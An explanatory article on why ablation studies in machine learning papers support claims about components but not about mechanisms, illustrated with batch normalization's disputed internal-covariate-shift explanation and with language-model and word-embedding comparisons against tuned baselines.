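# Post hoc explanations of ablation results in machine learning papers

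## What an ablation shows and what it leaves open

Many machine learning papers propose a method, report that it beats earlier methods on a standard test, and include an ablation study, which measures how the score changes when each piece of the method is removed. Removing one piece might lower the score by two points, and removing another might lower it by three. The papers often also explain why each piece helps, but in many cases no experiment supports the explanation, and the authors thought of it only after seeing the result. Such an explanation is called post hoc, and it can be wrong even when all the reported scores are accurate.

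### The parts of the experiment

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets groups compare their systems on the same task. The well-known ImageNet benchmark requires a system to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The baseline is the system against which authors compare a new method. Both have hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training. The usual example is the learning rate, which governs how far the system's internal numbers move at each training step. Scores can depend heavily on these settings. If a group spends a month adjusting its own method but copies the baseline's settings from an old paper, part of the reported gain may come from the extra adjustment.

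Chance also affects ablation results. A neural network starts from random values and usually sees its training examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes those random choices, and runs that differ only in the seed finish with different scores. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide to experimental practice for engineers and computer scientists, adds that results can vary even with a fixed seed because of parallel arithmetic on graphics processors. The guide recommends running several seeds and reporting the spread.

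An ablation study removes or replaces one part of a system, called the component, and measures how performance changes. The component can be almost anything, such as a network layer, a dataset, a training step, or a term in the loss (the quantity that training pushes down). The guide describes three designs. In leave-one-out, researchers remove one component at a time from the full system. In add-one-in, they start from the baseline and add the components one after another. In a component swap, they replace the component with a simpler or standard alternative, and the guide rates this as the most rigorous design wherever a natural alternative exists. A swap can help avoid a problem with plain removal, which can change several things at once, as when removing a layer also makes the network smaller.

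### From brain lesions to software

The term "ablation" comes from biology, where neuroscientists have long damaged or removed a small region of an animal's brain and then watched which abilities suffered. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on how to analyse neural networks, explains that if the lesion impairs a behaviour, researchers assume that the region helps produce it.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, carried the term over to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) recount in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* that Newell had in mind programs made of many separate modules of knowledge. Engineers had designed every module, yet they often could not tell how much each one contributed. Removing a module was a practical way to find out. The method works only on systems that degrade gracefully,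 because a program that crashes whenever anything is missing produces the same result no matter which part is removed.

Usage has loosened since then. Hütten and colleagues observe that authors now use the term when they sweep hyperparameters, omit or replace modules, or reroute information inside a network. They also observe a shift in purpose, with authors often running ablations to justify a design choice in retrospect, by showing that the new module brings a measurable benefit, and seldom to learn how the system works inside. *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well AI systems can plan ablations, gives the AI a similar working definition. It describes the aim as attributing a method's performance to its major components, which can mean changing a part as well as removing it.

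Ablation can mean leaving a component out and training the system from the start, or disabling it in a network that has already been trained. The two procedures can give different results. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) disabled groups of filters in a trained image-recognition network and then resumed training. Most of the lost accuracy came back within a single round, even when they had disabled up to 80 per cent of the filters in one layer. The initial drop in accuracy showed how much the trained network depended on those filters, but it was a poor guide to how well the network could do without them after further training.

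Hütten and colleagues found the same gap with DETR, a network that locates and labels objects in photographs. DETR's designers had tested changes to it before training. Removing the whole encoder, the stage that processes the image, lowered average precision by 3.9 points, while taking the predictions from the first block of the decoder instead of the last lowered it by 8.2. From these figures, Hütten and colleagues predicted that the decoder's attention layers would be the most sensitive part of the trained network and the encoder's the least. They then set a random half of the weights in the encoder's attention layers to zero, and accuracy in locating objects fell by 39 points, the largest drop for any part they tested. The predicted ranking was clearly wrong, although the 39-point and 3.9-point drops can't be compared directly because they use different measures.

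An ablation can also fail to remove the intended part. Language models contain many small parallel units called attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) documents that a natural way of writing the code to switch off one head does not isolate that head, because it acts after the network has mixed the output of all the heads together. The choice of score matters too. GPT-2 small, an early language model, scored 0.0 per cent on the paper's arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its score. With a finer measure and proper controls, five of the model's 144 heads had a larger effect than randomly chosen heads or heads from the same layers, but the evidence that those five served the copying task in particular was not robust.

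### Three claims and one experiment

A paper with a benchmark score, an ablation table and an explanation makes three kinds of claim. The performance claim is that the method scores higher than the baseline. The component claim is that a given component causes part of the gain. The mechanism claim is that the component does so through a particular process, usually the one its designers had in mind.

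An ablation directly tests only the component claim, not the mechanism claim. The performance claim comes from the comparison with the baseline. To see how much work it takes to establish the component claim alone, suppose a method adds two components, A and B, to a baseline.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 |
| Baseline with A | 81 |
| Baseline with B | 82 |
| Baseline with A and B | 84 |

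The full method raises the score from 80 to 84. Removing A lowers it to 82, a drop of 2 points, and removing B lowers it to 81, a drop of 3. A leave-one-out table would therefore attribute 5 points to the two components, although the total gain is only 4. Alone, A adds 1 point and B adds 2, but together they add 4. The extra point is lost when either component is removed, so the leave-one-out design counts it twice.

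Adding the components one at a time avoids the double counting, but the result then depends on the order. If A is added first, A gets 1 point and B gets 3. If B is added first, each gets 2. Averaging over the two orders gives A 1.5 and B 2.5, which sum to 4. This average is a convention for sharing credit, and no experiment could show it to be the true division, because one of the 4 points appears only when both components are present.

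Components can also substitute for each other. If a model scored 80 without components A and B, and 84 with either or both, removing only one from the full model would not lower the score. A leave-one-out table would therefore make both look useless, even though removing both would lower the score by 4 points. Meyes and colleagues measured a milder version of this in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, where disabling two units together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from disabling each alone.

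The cure is to test every combination, and it gets expensive quickly. Two components need four systems; ten components need 1,024, and each system needs several seeds. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives a rule of thumb for how many. Let Δ be the smallest difference worth detecting, and let s be the standard deviation, from seed to seed, of the difference between the two systems. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of paired runs is roughly

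n ≈ 8 / (Δ/s)²

If s is 2 points, it takes about 8 pairs of runs to detect the 2 points that A contributes to the full method, and about 32 to detect the single point that A adds to the bare baseline. The guide lists ablations with a single seed and a single setting as a common failing.

### Why a clean figure does not explain itself

Suppose the authors have done all of this, and removing A lowers the score by 2 points, with very little uncertainty. Suppose also that A is a term they added to the loss to make the network's units less redundant, so that fewer of them carry the same information. They write that A helps because it reduces redundancy.

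That may be so, but the extra term might also discourage the network from memorizing its training examples, as many added penalties do. It might change the size of the training steps, in which case a different learning rate would have helped the baseline just as much. Or it might steady only the first few hundred steps. All of these explanations are consistent with the score falling by 2 points when A is removed. Running the ablation on a hundred more seeds would make the figure more precise but wouldn't help the authors choose between the explanations. To do that, they would have to examine the process itself, for instance by measuring redundancy and testing whether the score still changes with redundancy when something other than A alters it. Redundancy here is a mediator, a measurable quantity through which, according to the explanation, the component affects performance.

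The gap is easiest to see in a system whose workings are already known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. In a simulation exact to the transistor, they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the remaining transistors stopped exactly one game. By the logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

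That description of the transistor's purpose is false, because the transistors carry out elementary operations, such as adding two binary digits, that are not specific to any game. The error arose even though the system was deterministic and each part could be controlled perfectly, which made the experiment cleaner than anything possible in a brain or in most machine learning. The findings about individual components were all true, including that Donkey Kong does not start without this transistor, but they did not establish what the transistor is for. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of running a whole game. Machine learning benchmarks are closer to the whole game, since one score usually combines many abilities.

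Causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about cause and effect from data, ranks claims at three strengths, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association is a pattern in observed data, such as that systems with component A tend to score higher, perhaps only because well-funded groups use A. An intervention claim concerns what happens when someone changes A and leaves the rest alone. A counterfactual claim concerns what would have happened in a case that went otherwise. For example, if a run had A and scored 84, what would it have scored if A had been present but had not affected redundancy? Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that data of one strength almost always leave claims of the higher strengths undetermined, unless the researcher adds assumptions about how the system works. An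 ablation is an intervention on the component, but the share of the component's effect that passes through a given mediator is, in general, a counterfactual quantity.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ranking to research on the insides of language models. One of its examples is refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. If researchers alter some internal activity and the model refuses less often, they may conclude that the alteration changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. The evidence only narrows the possibilities to a set of internal arrangements that could all have produced the same measurements. The same applies to A and its 2 points.

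### Lipton and Steinhardt's complaints

Machine learning researchers have made this criticism of their own field for some time. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four habits they believed were spreading. Two of them, using mathematics to impress and using loaded terms, concern presentation more broadly, and the other two concern what authors claim about their results.

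One complaint is that papers present speculation as explanation. Authors state an intuition about why a method works in the same way they state their findings, and readers accept it because it appears in a scientific paper by experts. Lipton and Steinhardt's main example is the original explanation of batch normalization, a widely used training technique. Its inventors never defined the key term precisely enough for the explanation to be true or false. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize an earlier paper of Steinhardt's, which said that data with many dimensions give an attacker more room to construct attacks but included no experiment on the effect of dimension. They do not object to speculation that is labeled as such. They praise the paper on dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, for keeping its long comparison of the technique to sexual reproduction within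 a section headed "Motivation".

Lipton and Steinhardt complain that authors fail to identify what improved their results. If a paper proposes several changes together without a proper ablation, readers believe that all of them are necessary when perhaps only one raised the score. Sometimes none of them did. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a run of published improvements in language modelling that turned out to come from better hyperparameter tuning. They suspect that peer review encourages this, because reviewers reward technical novelty and careful tuning does not look novel.

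The same paper often deserves both complaints, but they call for different remedies. A good ablation can completely fix a failure to identify the source of gains, which is a gap in the component claim. Speculation presented as explanation is a fault in the mechanism claim, and an ablation does little to address it. Adding the ablation may even make the speculation harder to notice, because an explanation printed beside a careful table looks as though the ablation had tested it.

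Lipton and Steinhardt recommend ablations, along with error analysis and robustness checks, but they also write that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". It is unnecessary when another kind of study can explain the result. They cite Danqi Chen and colleagues, who went through the questions in a reading-comprehension benchmark built from news stories and found that a reader could answer 73 per cent of them from a single sentence. That finding changed what a high score on the benchmark meant, and it didn't require removing a component. The microprocessor example shows why ablation is insufficient.

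Lipton and Steinhardt fairly report the case against requiring more rigour. The 2012 ImageNet paper that set off the boom in deep learning combined several techniques without ablating them, and some later proved unnecessary. Its results were so important, and the experiments took so much computation, that waiting for the ablations might have been a loss to everyone. Critics of an early draft of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper argued more generally that the field may make more progress with a fast, untidy literature than with a slow, clean one. Lipton and Steinhardt answer that the extra work is often only a few days of experiments and more careful writing. The time and computation required are a reasonable defence for omitting an experiment, but a much weaker one for stating an untested explanation as fact, because writing "we suspect" takes no computing time.

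### Four ways an explanation can fail

An account of why a component helps takes for granted that there was a gain and that this component produced it. It can therefore go wrong before the question of mechanism even comes up. In the example of A, the redundancy story could fail in any of these ways:

1. There is no gain once someone tunes the baseline. A better learning rate might lift the plain system from 80 to 84, after which adding A and B changes nothing. An ablation table will not reveal this if every row in it uses the settings that suited the full method.

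2. Another component produced the gain. Perhaps the code for A also rescales the input data, a detail the authors did not think worth reporting, and the rescaling does the work. An ablation can catch this, but only if someone thinks to list the rescaling as a component and remove it separately.

3. The component is right and the mechanism is wrong. Removing A from the full method does cost 2 points, on one seed after another and with every system well tuned, but A helps by steadying the early steps of training, and redundancy has nothing to do with it. Here the ablation table is entirely correct.

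4. The mechanism is right but holds only in narrow conditions. A does reduce redundancy, and less redundancy does raise the score, in small networks on the one benchmark that the authors used. A larger network, or a different kind of data, may have no harmful redundancy to remove, and an engineer who adds A there on the strength of the explanation gets nothing for it.

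## Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

Few researchers dispute that batch normalization helps to train neural networks, but later experiments have cast serious doubt on its inventors' explanation of why it does. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) put that explanation in the title of their paper, *Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift*.

### The method and its intended mechanism

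A unit in a network produces one number, its activation, for each training example. Training proceeds in steps, and each step uses a small group of examples called a mini-batch. Suppose that a unit's activations for the m examples in a mini-batch are x₁ to xₘ. Batch normalization subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result:

μ = (1/m) Σ xᵢ

σ² = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

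x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its other parameters, and it can undo the normalization by setting γ to the original standard deviation and β to the original mean. If the activations are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the normalized values are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in an earlier layer doubled all four activations, the normalized values would stay the same. After training, the network uses fixed averages from the training data, so its output for one picture does not depend on the others in the batch.

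In this explanation, a layer has to keep adjusting during training because its inputs are the outputs of the layers below, which change as those layers learn. Statisticians already used "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs to a whole learning system. Ioffe and Szegedy extended the term to the parts of a network, defining internal covariate shift as "the change in the distribution of network activations" that results from parameter changes during training. They expected the shift to do most harm in networks with sigmoid units, whose response is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs. A unit learns very slowly if its inputs drift into the flat region. Normalization holds the mean and variance steady, which should keep the inputs out of that region and reduce how much the next layer has to adjust.

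The paper says that the idea of reducing internal covariate shift motivated the design of batch normalization, so this explanation may well have come before the results, but it still needed to be tested. The paper also mentions other possible benefits, including tolerance of higher learning rates and a useful randomness from mixing each example with others in its batch.

### The original evidence

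The evidence that batch normalization speeds up training is good. Ioffe and Szegedy trained Inception, an image-recognition network, on ImageNet and counted how many steps versions with batch normalization needed to match its best accuracy.

| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
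| With batch normalization and other changes, learning rate × 5 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With batch normalization and other changes, learning rate × 30 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The abstract's figure of 14 times fewer training steps compares the first row with the third. The third-row network included seven changes besides normalization, among them a higher learning rate, the removal of dropout and more thorough shuffling of the training images. Some of these changes depend on normalization. When the authors raised the original network's learning rate fivefold, its parameters overflowed. But the shuffling, which added about 1 point of accuracy, could also have helped the baseline. The second row gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of normalization alone, which reduced training steps by a factor of about 2.3.

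The evidence for the mechanism is much weaker. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units, the authors plotted the inputs to one "typical" unit during training. With normalization, the distribution stayed steadier and the network was more accurate. The plot shows that normalization changed the proposed mediator, at least in that unit, but not that the steadier distribution caused the better accuracy.

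A further experiment did not test the mechanism, although Ioffe and Szegedy wrote that it verified the benefit of reducing internal covariate shift. They trained Inception with sigmoid units and reached 69.8 per cent accuracy with batch normalization, while the same network without it never did better than chance. This compared networks with and without the component, but they reported no measurement of the shift in either. The following year, *Normalization Propagation* (2016) proposed an alternative method and treated internal covariate shift as a problem that Ioffe and Szegedy had identified.

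### Three tests of the explanation

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) ran the missing tests of whether batch normalization reduces internal covariate shift. They worked mainly with VGG, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Batch normalization raised the network's test accuracy from 80 to 83 per cent and made training much faster. But when they plotted the distributions of a layer's inputs over time, these looked about equally stable with and without batch normalization.

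They then deliberately put the instability back by rescaling and shifting every unit's activations by random amounts after each normalization layer, with new amounts drawn at every training step. The shift lay between −0.5 and 0.5 and the scale between 1 and 1.25, with a little extra variation between examples. This made the distribution of inputs to the layers above change constantly, and by more than in the network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one, and far better than the unnormalized one. If normalization helped by keeping the mean and variance of layer inputs steady, the noise should have removed the benefit, so the result rules out that explanation for this network.

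The noise experiment does not show that unstable inputs are harmless, because the same noise stopped the network without normalization from training at all. Normalized networks apparently tolerate the noise, perhaps because the next normalization layer removes part of it. That tolerance would be a real benefit, but it is different from the one in the original account, since the inputs to the layers were still shifting.

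A defender could reply that the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure, because the harm was supposed to come from layers having to readjust when the layers below them change. Santurkar and colleagues measured this readjustment directly, using the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that training is about to make to a layer's parameters. They computed a layer's gradient, G, then updated all the earlier layers and computed the gradient again on the same examples, giving G′. They defined internal covariate shift as the size of the difference, ‖G − G′‖. The shift would be zero if the earlier layers' updates did not affect how this layer should change.

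By this measure, the normalized networks had as much shift as the others, and often more. The difference was greatest in a 25-layer linear network trained on artificial data, using the whole dataset at every step. This network had almost no shift throughout training without normalization. Adding normalization made G and G′ nearly uncorrelated, yet the network learned much better. On this definition, batch normalization does not reduce the shift, so a reduction in shift cannot be what speeds up training.

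In the last test, the authors kept the step that centres the activations but replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. These alternatives do not hold the variance fixed, and they let the distributions shift more than in an unnormalized network. Networks using any of them trained about as well as those using batch normalization, and in the 25-layer network the version with absolute values did better. The benefit therefore does not require controlling both the mean and the variance.

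These experiments cover few architectures, and the gradient-based definition came from the critics, not the inventors. Someone could always propose another definition under which batch normalization does reduce the shift. Lipton and Steinhardt complained that the term was too vague to be true or false, and this vagueness leaves room for such a redefinition. But anyone who proposes one would also have to show that the newly defined shift affects training.

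### A smoother loss landscape

Santurkar and colleagues offered a replacement explanation. The loss depends on all of a network's parameters, and researchers often picture it as a landscape in which training walks downhill. On rough ground the slope underfoot is a poor guide to the slope one step ahead, so only short steps are safe. Batch normalization, on this account, makes the ground smoother. Formally, a function f is β-smooth if

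‖∇f(a) − ∇f(b)‖ ≤ β‖a − b‖

for any two points a and b, where ∇f is the gradient. A small β means that the gradient changes slowly.

At many moments in training, the authors moved different distances along the gradient and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training the gradient changed far less in the normalized network, by a factor of almost 100. They also proved a bound for a single normalization layer. Let L be the loss without it and L̂ the loss with it, and take gradients with respect to the activations that enter the normalization. Then

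‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖∇L‖² − (1/m)⟨1, ∇L⟩² − (1/m)⟨∇L, x̂⟩²)

Both subtracted terms are squares, so they can only lower the bound. Normalization can make the slope steeper only if γ is larger than σ. The proof treats γ and β as constants and compares the two networks at one moment with the same parameters, so it does not cover training, during which their parameters diverge.

This is better evidence than the 2015 plot of one unit, but it has a similar gap. It shows that batch normalization smooths the loss landscape, and that several other normalizers that train well do too. The noise test changed covariate shift directly to see whether training speed followed. No experiment did the same for smoothness, either by making the landscape of a normalized network rougher or by smoothing that of an unnormalized one by other means.

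Later measurements weakened the link further. In *PyHessian*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) examined the curvature of the loss in residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers. One of their measures was the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. In networks of 32 and 38 layers, removing batch normalization made the landscape much sharper, and accuracy fell from about 92 per cent to 67 and 54 per cent respectively, as the smoothness explanation would predict. In a 20-layer network, removing it made the landscape flatter, but accuracy still fell, from 92.01 to 87.27 per cent. The largest eigenvalue near the end of training was about 150 with normalization and 100 without it.

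Both sets of measurements can be right, because Santurkar and colleagues measured mainly along the direction of the gradient and used a different kind of network. But a smoother landscape could explain the benefit of batch normalization only in deeper networks.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, raised a more basic difficulty. They trained networks using the whole dataset at every step and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which they call the sharpness. On a one-dimensional quadratic with curvature a, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by (1 − ηa). If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In real networks, however, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there without training breaking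 down.

This happened with and without batch normalization. At the same learning rate, both networks settled at about the same sharpness, but the normalized one still trained faster. The curvature in these runs was partly a consequence of the learning rate, so it is hard to treat it as the cause of faster training.

Cohen and colleagues also re-examined the 2018 evidence. In one of the original plots, for a learning rate of 0.1, the measure of smoothness hovers around 20 for both networks, which is 2 divided by the learning rate. The normalized network's curve is more regular but not lower. The large difference for the 25-layer network appeared because the 2018 study measured the gradient's change over distances up to 30 times the length of a training step, and it vanished over the length of an actual step. Cohen and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that normalization improves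 smoothness along the training path. They allowed that the difference at longer distances might explain why normalized networks tolerate larger steps. Their own batch normalization experiments used small networks and computed each step on the full dataset, and they report that with ordinary mini-batches the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value.

### Larger learning rates

The learning rate is a possible mediator, and an unusually convenient one because researchers can set it directly. In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) varied it in a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. With batch normalization, the network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and needed 165 passes through the data. Without it, training failed unless they cut the rate to 0.0001, and then it took about 2,400 passes and ended at a lower accuracy.

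They then trained the normalized network at a learning rate of 0.0001 as well. Averaged over five runs, it did no better on test images than the unnormalized one. An intermediate rate of 0.003 gave intermediate results. The advantage therefore disappeared when they lowered the learning rate but kept batch normalization in place. This is much stronger evidence for the learning rate as the mechanism than either covariate shift or smoothness had received.

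Higher learning rates do not account for all of batch normalization's benefit. In the 2015 experiments, Inception with batch normalization alone reached the target accuracy in less than half the steps at the original learning rate. Cohen and colleagues also saw normalized networks train faster at every learning rate they tried. Higher learning rates probably explain most of the benefit in very deep networks, which can barely train without normalization, and less of it in other networks.

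The finding also raises the question of why normalization permits higher learning rates. Bjorck and colleagues examined the updates that made unnormalized networks fail and found that activations grew from layer to layer until those near the output were orders of magnitude too large. Normalization resets the scale at each layer, so the growth cannot build up. Two interventions support this account. When they normalized only the end of the last block, the network could train at rates up to 0.03 and gained about two-thirds of the usual improvement. When they updated the mean and standard deviation only on every other batch, high rates no longer worked. The first result is also hard to reconcile with internal covariate shift, since the hidden layers were still exposed to changing inputs.

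Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, approached the problem by proof. They objected that smoothing could at best improve the constant factor in the speed of convergence, and could not change the type of convergence. Their alternative begins with the weights w that feed a unit. Batch normalization replaces them, in effect, with

w̃ = g · w / ‖w‖

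where the norm takes account of how the inputs vary. The direction of w and the length g become separate quantities, and training can adjust each without disturbing the other. For some simple learning problems they proved that this separation makes the error shrink by a constant factor at every step, where ordinary gradient descent slows down as it goes.

The central proofs assume normally distributed data and use a specially chosen step size. They show that the mechanism can produce a speed-up, but experiments are needed to test whether it produces the one in Inception. Weight normalization, an earlier method that separates length from direction without using any statistics of the data, provides some outside support because it brings similar gains in practice.

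### Transformers without normalization

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, usually contain layer normalization, a relative of batch normalization. It takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units for a single token, such as a word fragment or a patch of an image, and ignores the rest of the batch. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted what these layers do to their inputs and found S-shaped curves. About 99 per cent of values passed through almost in proportion, and the layers squashed the few extreme ones. The authors replaced each layer with a fixed curve of that shape, which they call Dynamic Tanh:

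DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

The network learns α, β and γ, and the layer computes no mean or variance. An image-recognition transformer scored 82.5 per cent on ImageNet with these layers and 82.3 per cent with layer normalization. For language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the training loss with these layers was within 0.01 of the loss with normalization.

These transformers therefore don't need to compute statistics. The authors explicitly hypothesized that normalization matters because it squashes extreme values. To test this, they replaced the tanh curve with other functions. Training broke down with a straight line but succeeded with other squashing curves. The learned α closely tracked one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so the layer still does a looser form of normalization.

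Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, refined the hypothesis by varying one property of the curve at a time. Curves that never level off also trained if they grew slowly enough, and lost only a few tenths of a point. The damage comes from growth that is too fast, which fits the runaway activations that Bjorck and colleagues saw in image networks. The best curve in their search, Derf, reached 82.8 per cent on the same task. Its training loss was higher than with normalization in all ten networks they measured, so its gains had to come from better performance on new data. They also suggest that a fixed curve overfits less because it adapts less, but this remains a hypothesis. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) supplies theory for both kinds of curve, but only for the network before training begins.

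None of this settles why batch normalization helps. Zhu and colleagues report that Dynamic Tanh struggles as a direct replacement for it in classic residual networks, so the two kinds of normalization may help for partly different reasons. The original explanation still appears in this literature. Chen and colleagues suggest that centring a curve on zero could reduce internal covariate shift. They show that off-centre curves do worse, but they don't measure internal covariate shift.

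### Whether the wrong explanation did any harm

One could argue that a vague or mistaken idea is still useful if it leads to a method as successful in practice as batch normalization. The idea of internal covariate shift shaped the design. Ioffe and Szegedy placed the normalization before each unit's nonlinear response because they expected it to stabilize the distribution best there, whereas an earlier method with different goals had placed a similar operation after the response. If they had waited for a correct theory, the method might have come years later. Santurkar and colleagues called the benefit of batch normalization "somewhat serendipitous".

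But an explanation also influences what other researchers try next. *Normalization Propagation* adopted the goal of removing internal covariate shift, though without using batch statistics, when nobody had shown that the goal mattered. Anyone who believed in it would have had little reason to try normalizers that let the distributions move, or a fixed curve that computes no statistics, yet both turned out to work. Two such curves are Dynamic Tanh, which came from looking at what normalization layers do to their inputs, and Derf, which came from testing the properties of curves one by one.

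The method's success justifies having had the idea and publishing it, but not the confidence with which Ioffe and Szegedy stated it. They were more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They wrote "we further conjecture" when proposing how normalization might affect gradients, and they left the precise effect to further study.

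## Language model designs and optimizers compared with tuned baselines

Batch normalization speeds up training, whatever the reason. In other cases, the gain shrank or vanished once researchers tuned the older method as carefully as the new one, so there was little left to explain. Some of the clearest examples come from language modelling.

### Three recurrent networks

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. In the 2010s, researchers usually scored such models by perplexity, which for a text of N words is

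perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came in position i. Lower is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 60 words, one of them correct, would score 60.

The standard design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997. It reads one word at a time and carries an internal state from each word to the next. By 2017 two newer designs had better published scores. One was the recurrent highway network (RHN), which has a deeper transition between states. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) describes this as a way to let the network spend more than one step of processing on each word. The other, NAS (short for "neural architecture search"), came from an automated search through thousands of candidates. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection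 of text, the published perplexities were 65.4 for the RHN and 64.0 for NAS, compared with 69.0 for an LSTM of similar size.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retrained all three designs under the same conditions. They gave each the same total number of parameters and tuned the hyperparameters with Google Vizier, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Vizier adjusted the learning rate, the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters), the share of parameters devoted to representing words, and several dropout rates. Tuning one four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The table gives the best test result for each design. On the Enwik8 dataset, models predict single characters and are scored in bits per character, where lower is again better.

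| Dataset and number of parameters | LSTM | RHN | NAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 10 million | 59.6 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Penn Treebank, 24 million | 58.3 | 62.2 | 59.7 |
| Wikitext-2, 10 million | 69.1 | 79.5 | 75.9 |
| Wikitext-2, 24 million | 65.9 | 75.6 | 69.8 |
| Enwik8, 27 million | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Enwik8, 46 million | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.33 |

The old design, the LSTM, won on both word-level datasets and tied with the RHN on Enwik8. The Enwik8 result is the weakest of the three, because training lasted only about a tenth as long as it had for the RHN's designers, and no model matched the RHN's best published score of 1.27. The LSTM had an advantage on the word-level datasets because it was tested at three depths and the other designs at one, but even its worst depth scored slightly better than either rival in every comparison there.

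Retraining the best models with new seeds changed perplexity by about 0.4 on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2, and the authors treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. By that standard the LSTM's lead is reliable, though its lead over NAS on the Penn Treebank is small at the larger model size.

All three designs improved on their published Penn Treebank scores, but the RHN gained only about 3 points and the LSTM more than 10. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the RHN's designers had already tuned it well, which is nearly unavoidable when people spend months developing a model. The LSTMs behind the earlier scores had not been tuned as carefully.

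Hyperparameter settings mattered at least as much as design. A 24-million-parameter LSTM scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with settings tuned on the Penn Treebank, but improved to 65.9 when tuned on Wikitext-2 itself. That improvement was larger than any gap between the designs at that size. Earlier papers had used settings tuned on the Penn Treebank for their Wikitext-2 results. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), written independently, also used a well-tuned LSTM to beat the more elaborate designs.

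The RHN's deeper transition may well help within an RHN, but it cannot explain an advantage over the LSTM, because the RHN had no advantage when both models were tuned equally.

### An earlier case: word embeddings

Two years earlier, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan had found much the same thing with word embeddings in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015). An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. Older methods built the lists by counting which words occur near each other. The popular program word2vec instead trained a small predictive model. Baroni and colleagues had systematically compared the two approaches in 2014 and found prediction clearly better.

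There was already a reason to doubt that prediction as such made the difference. Counting methods often score a word w and a neighbouring word c by their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

which is high when the two occur together more often than chance would suggest. Levy and Goldberg had shown that word2vec's main algorithm implicitly approximates a table of these same values, shifted by a constant.

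But word2vec also contained several design choices that its papers mentioned only in passing or not at all. One of them raises the count of each neighbouring word to the power 0.75 before turning the counts into probabilities. This makes rare words look a little more common, which corrects PMI's known tendency to exaggerate associations with rare words. When Levy and colleagues added the same smoothing to the counting formula, its scores rose by an average of more than 3 points per task. The 2014 comparison had used the smoothing for word2vec but not for the counting methods, and had also run one of those methods with a setting that badly hurt its performance.

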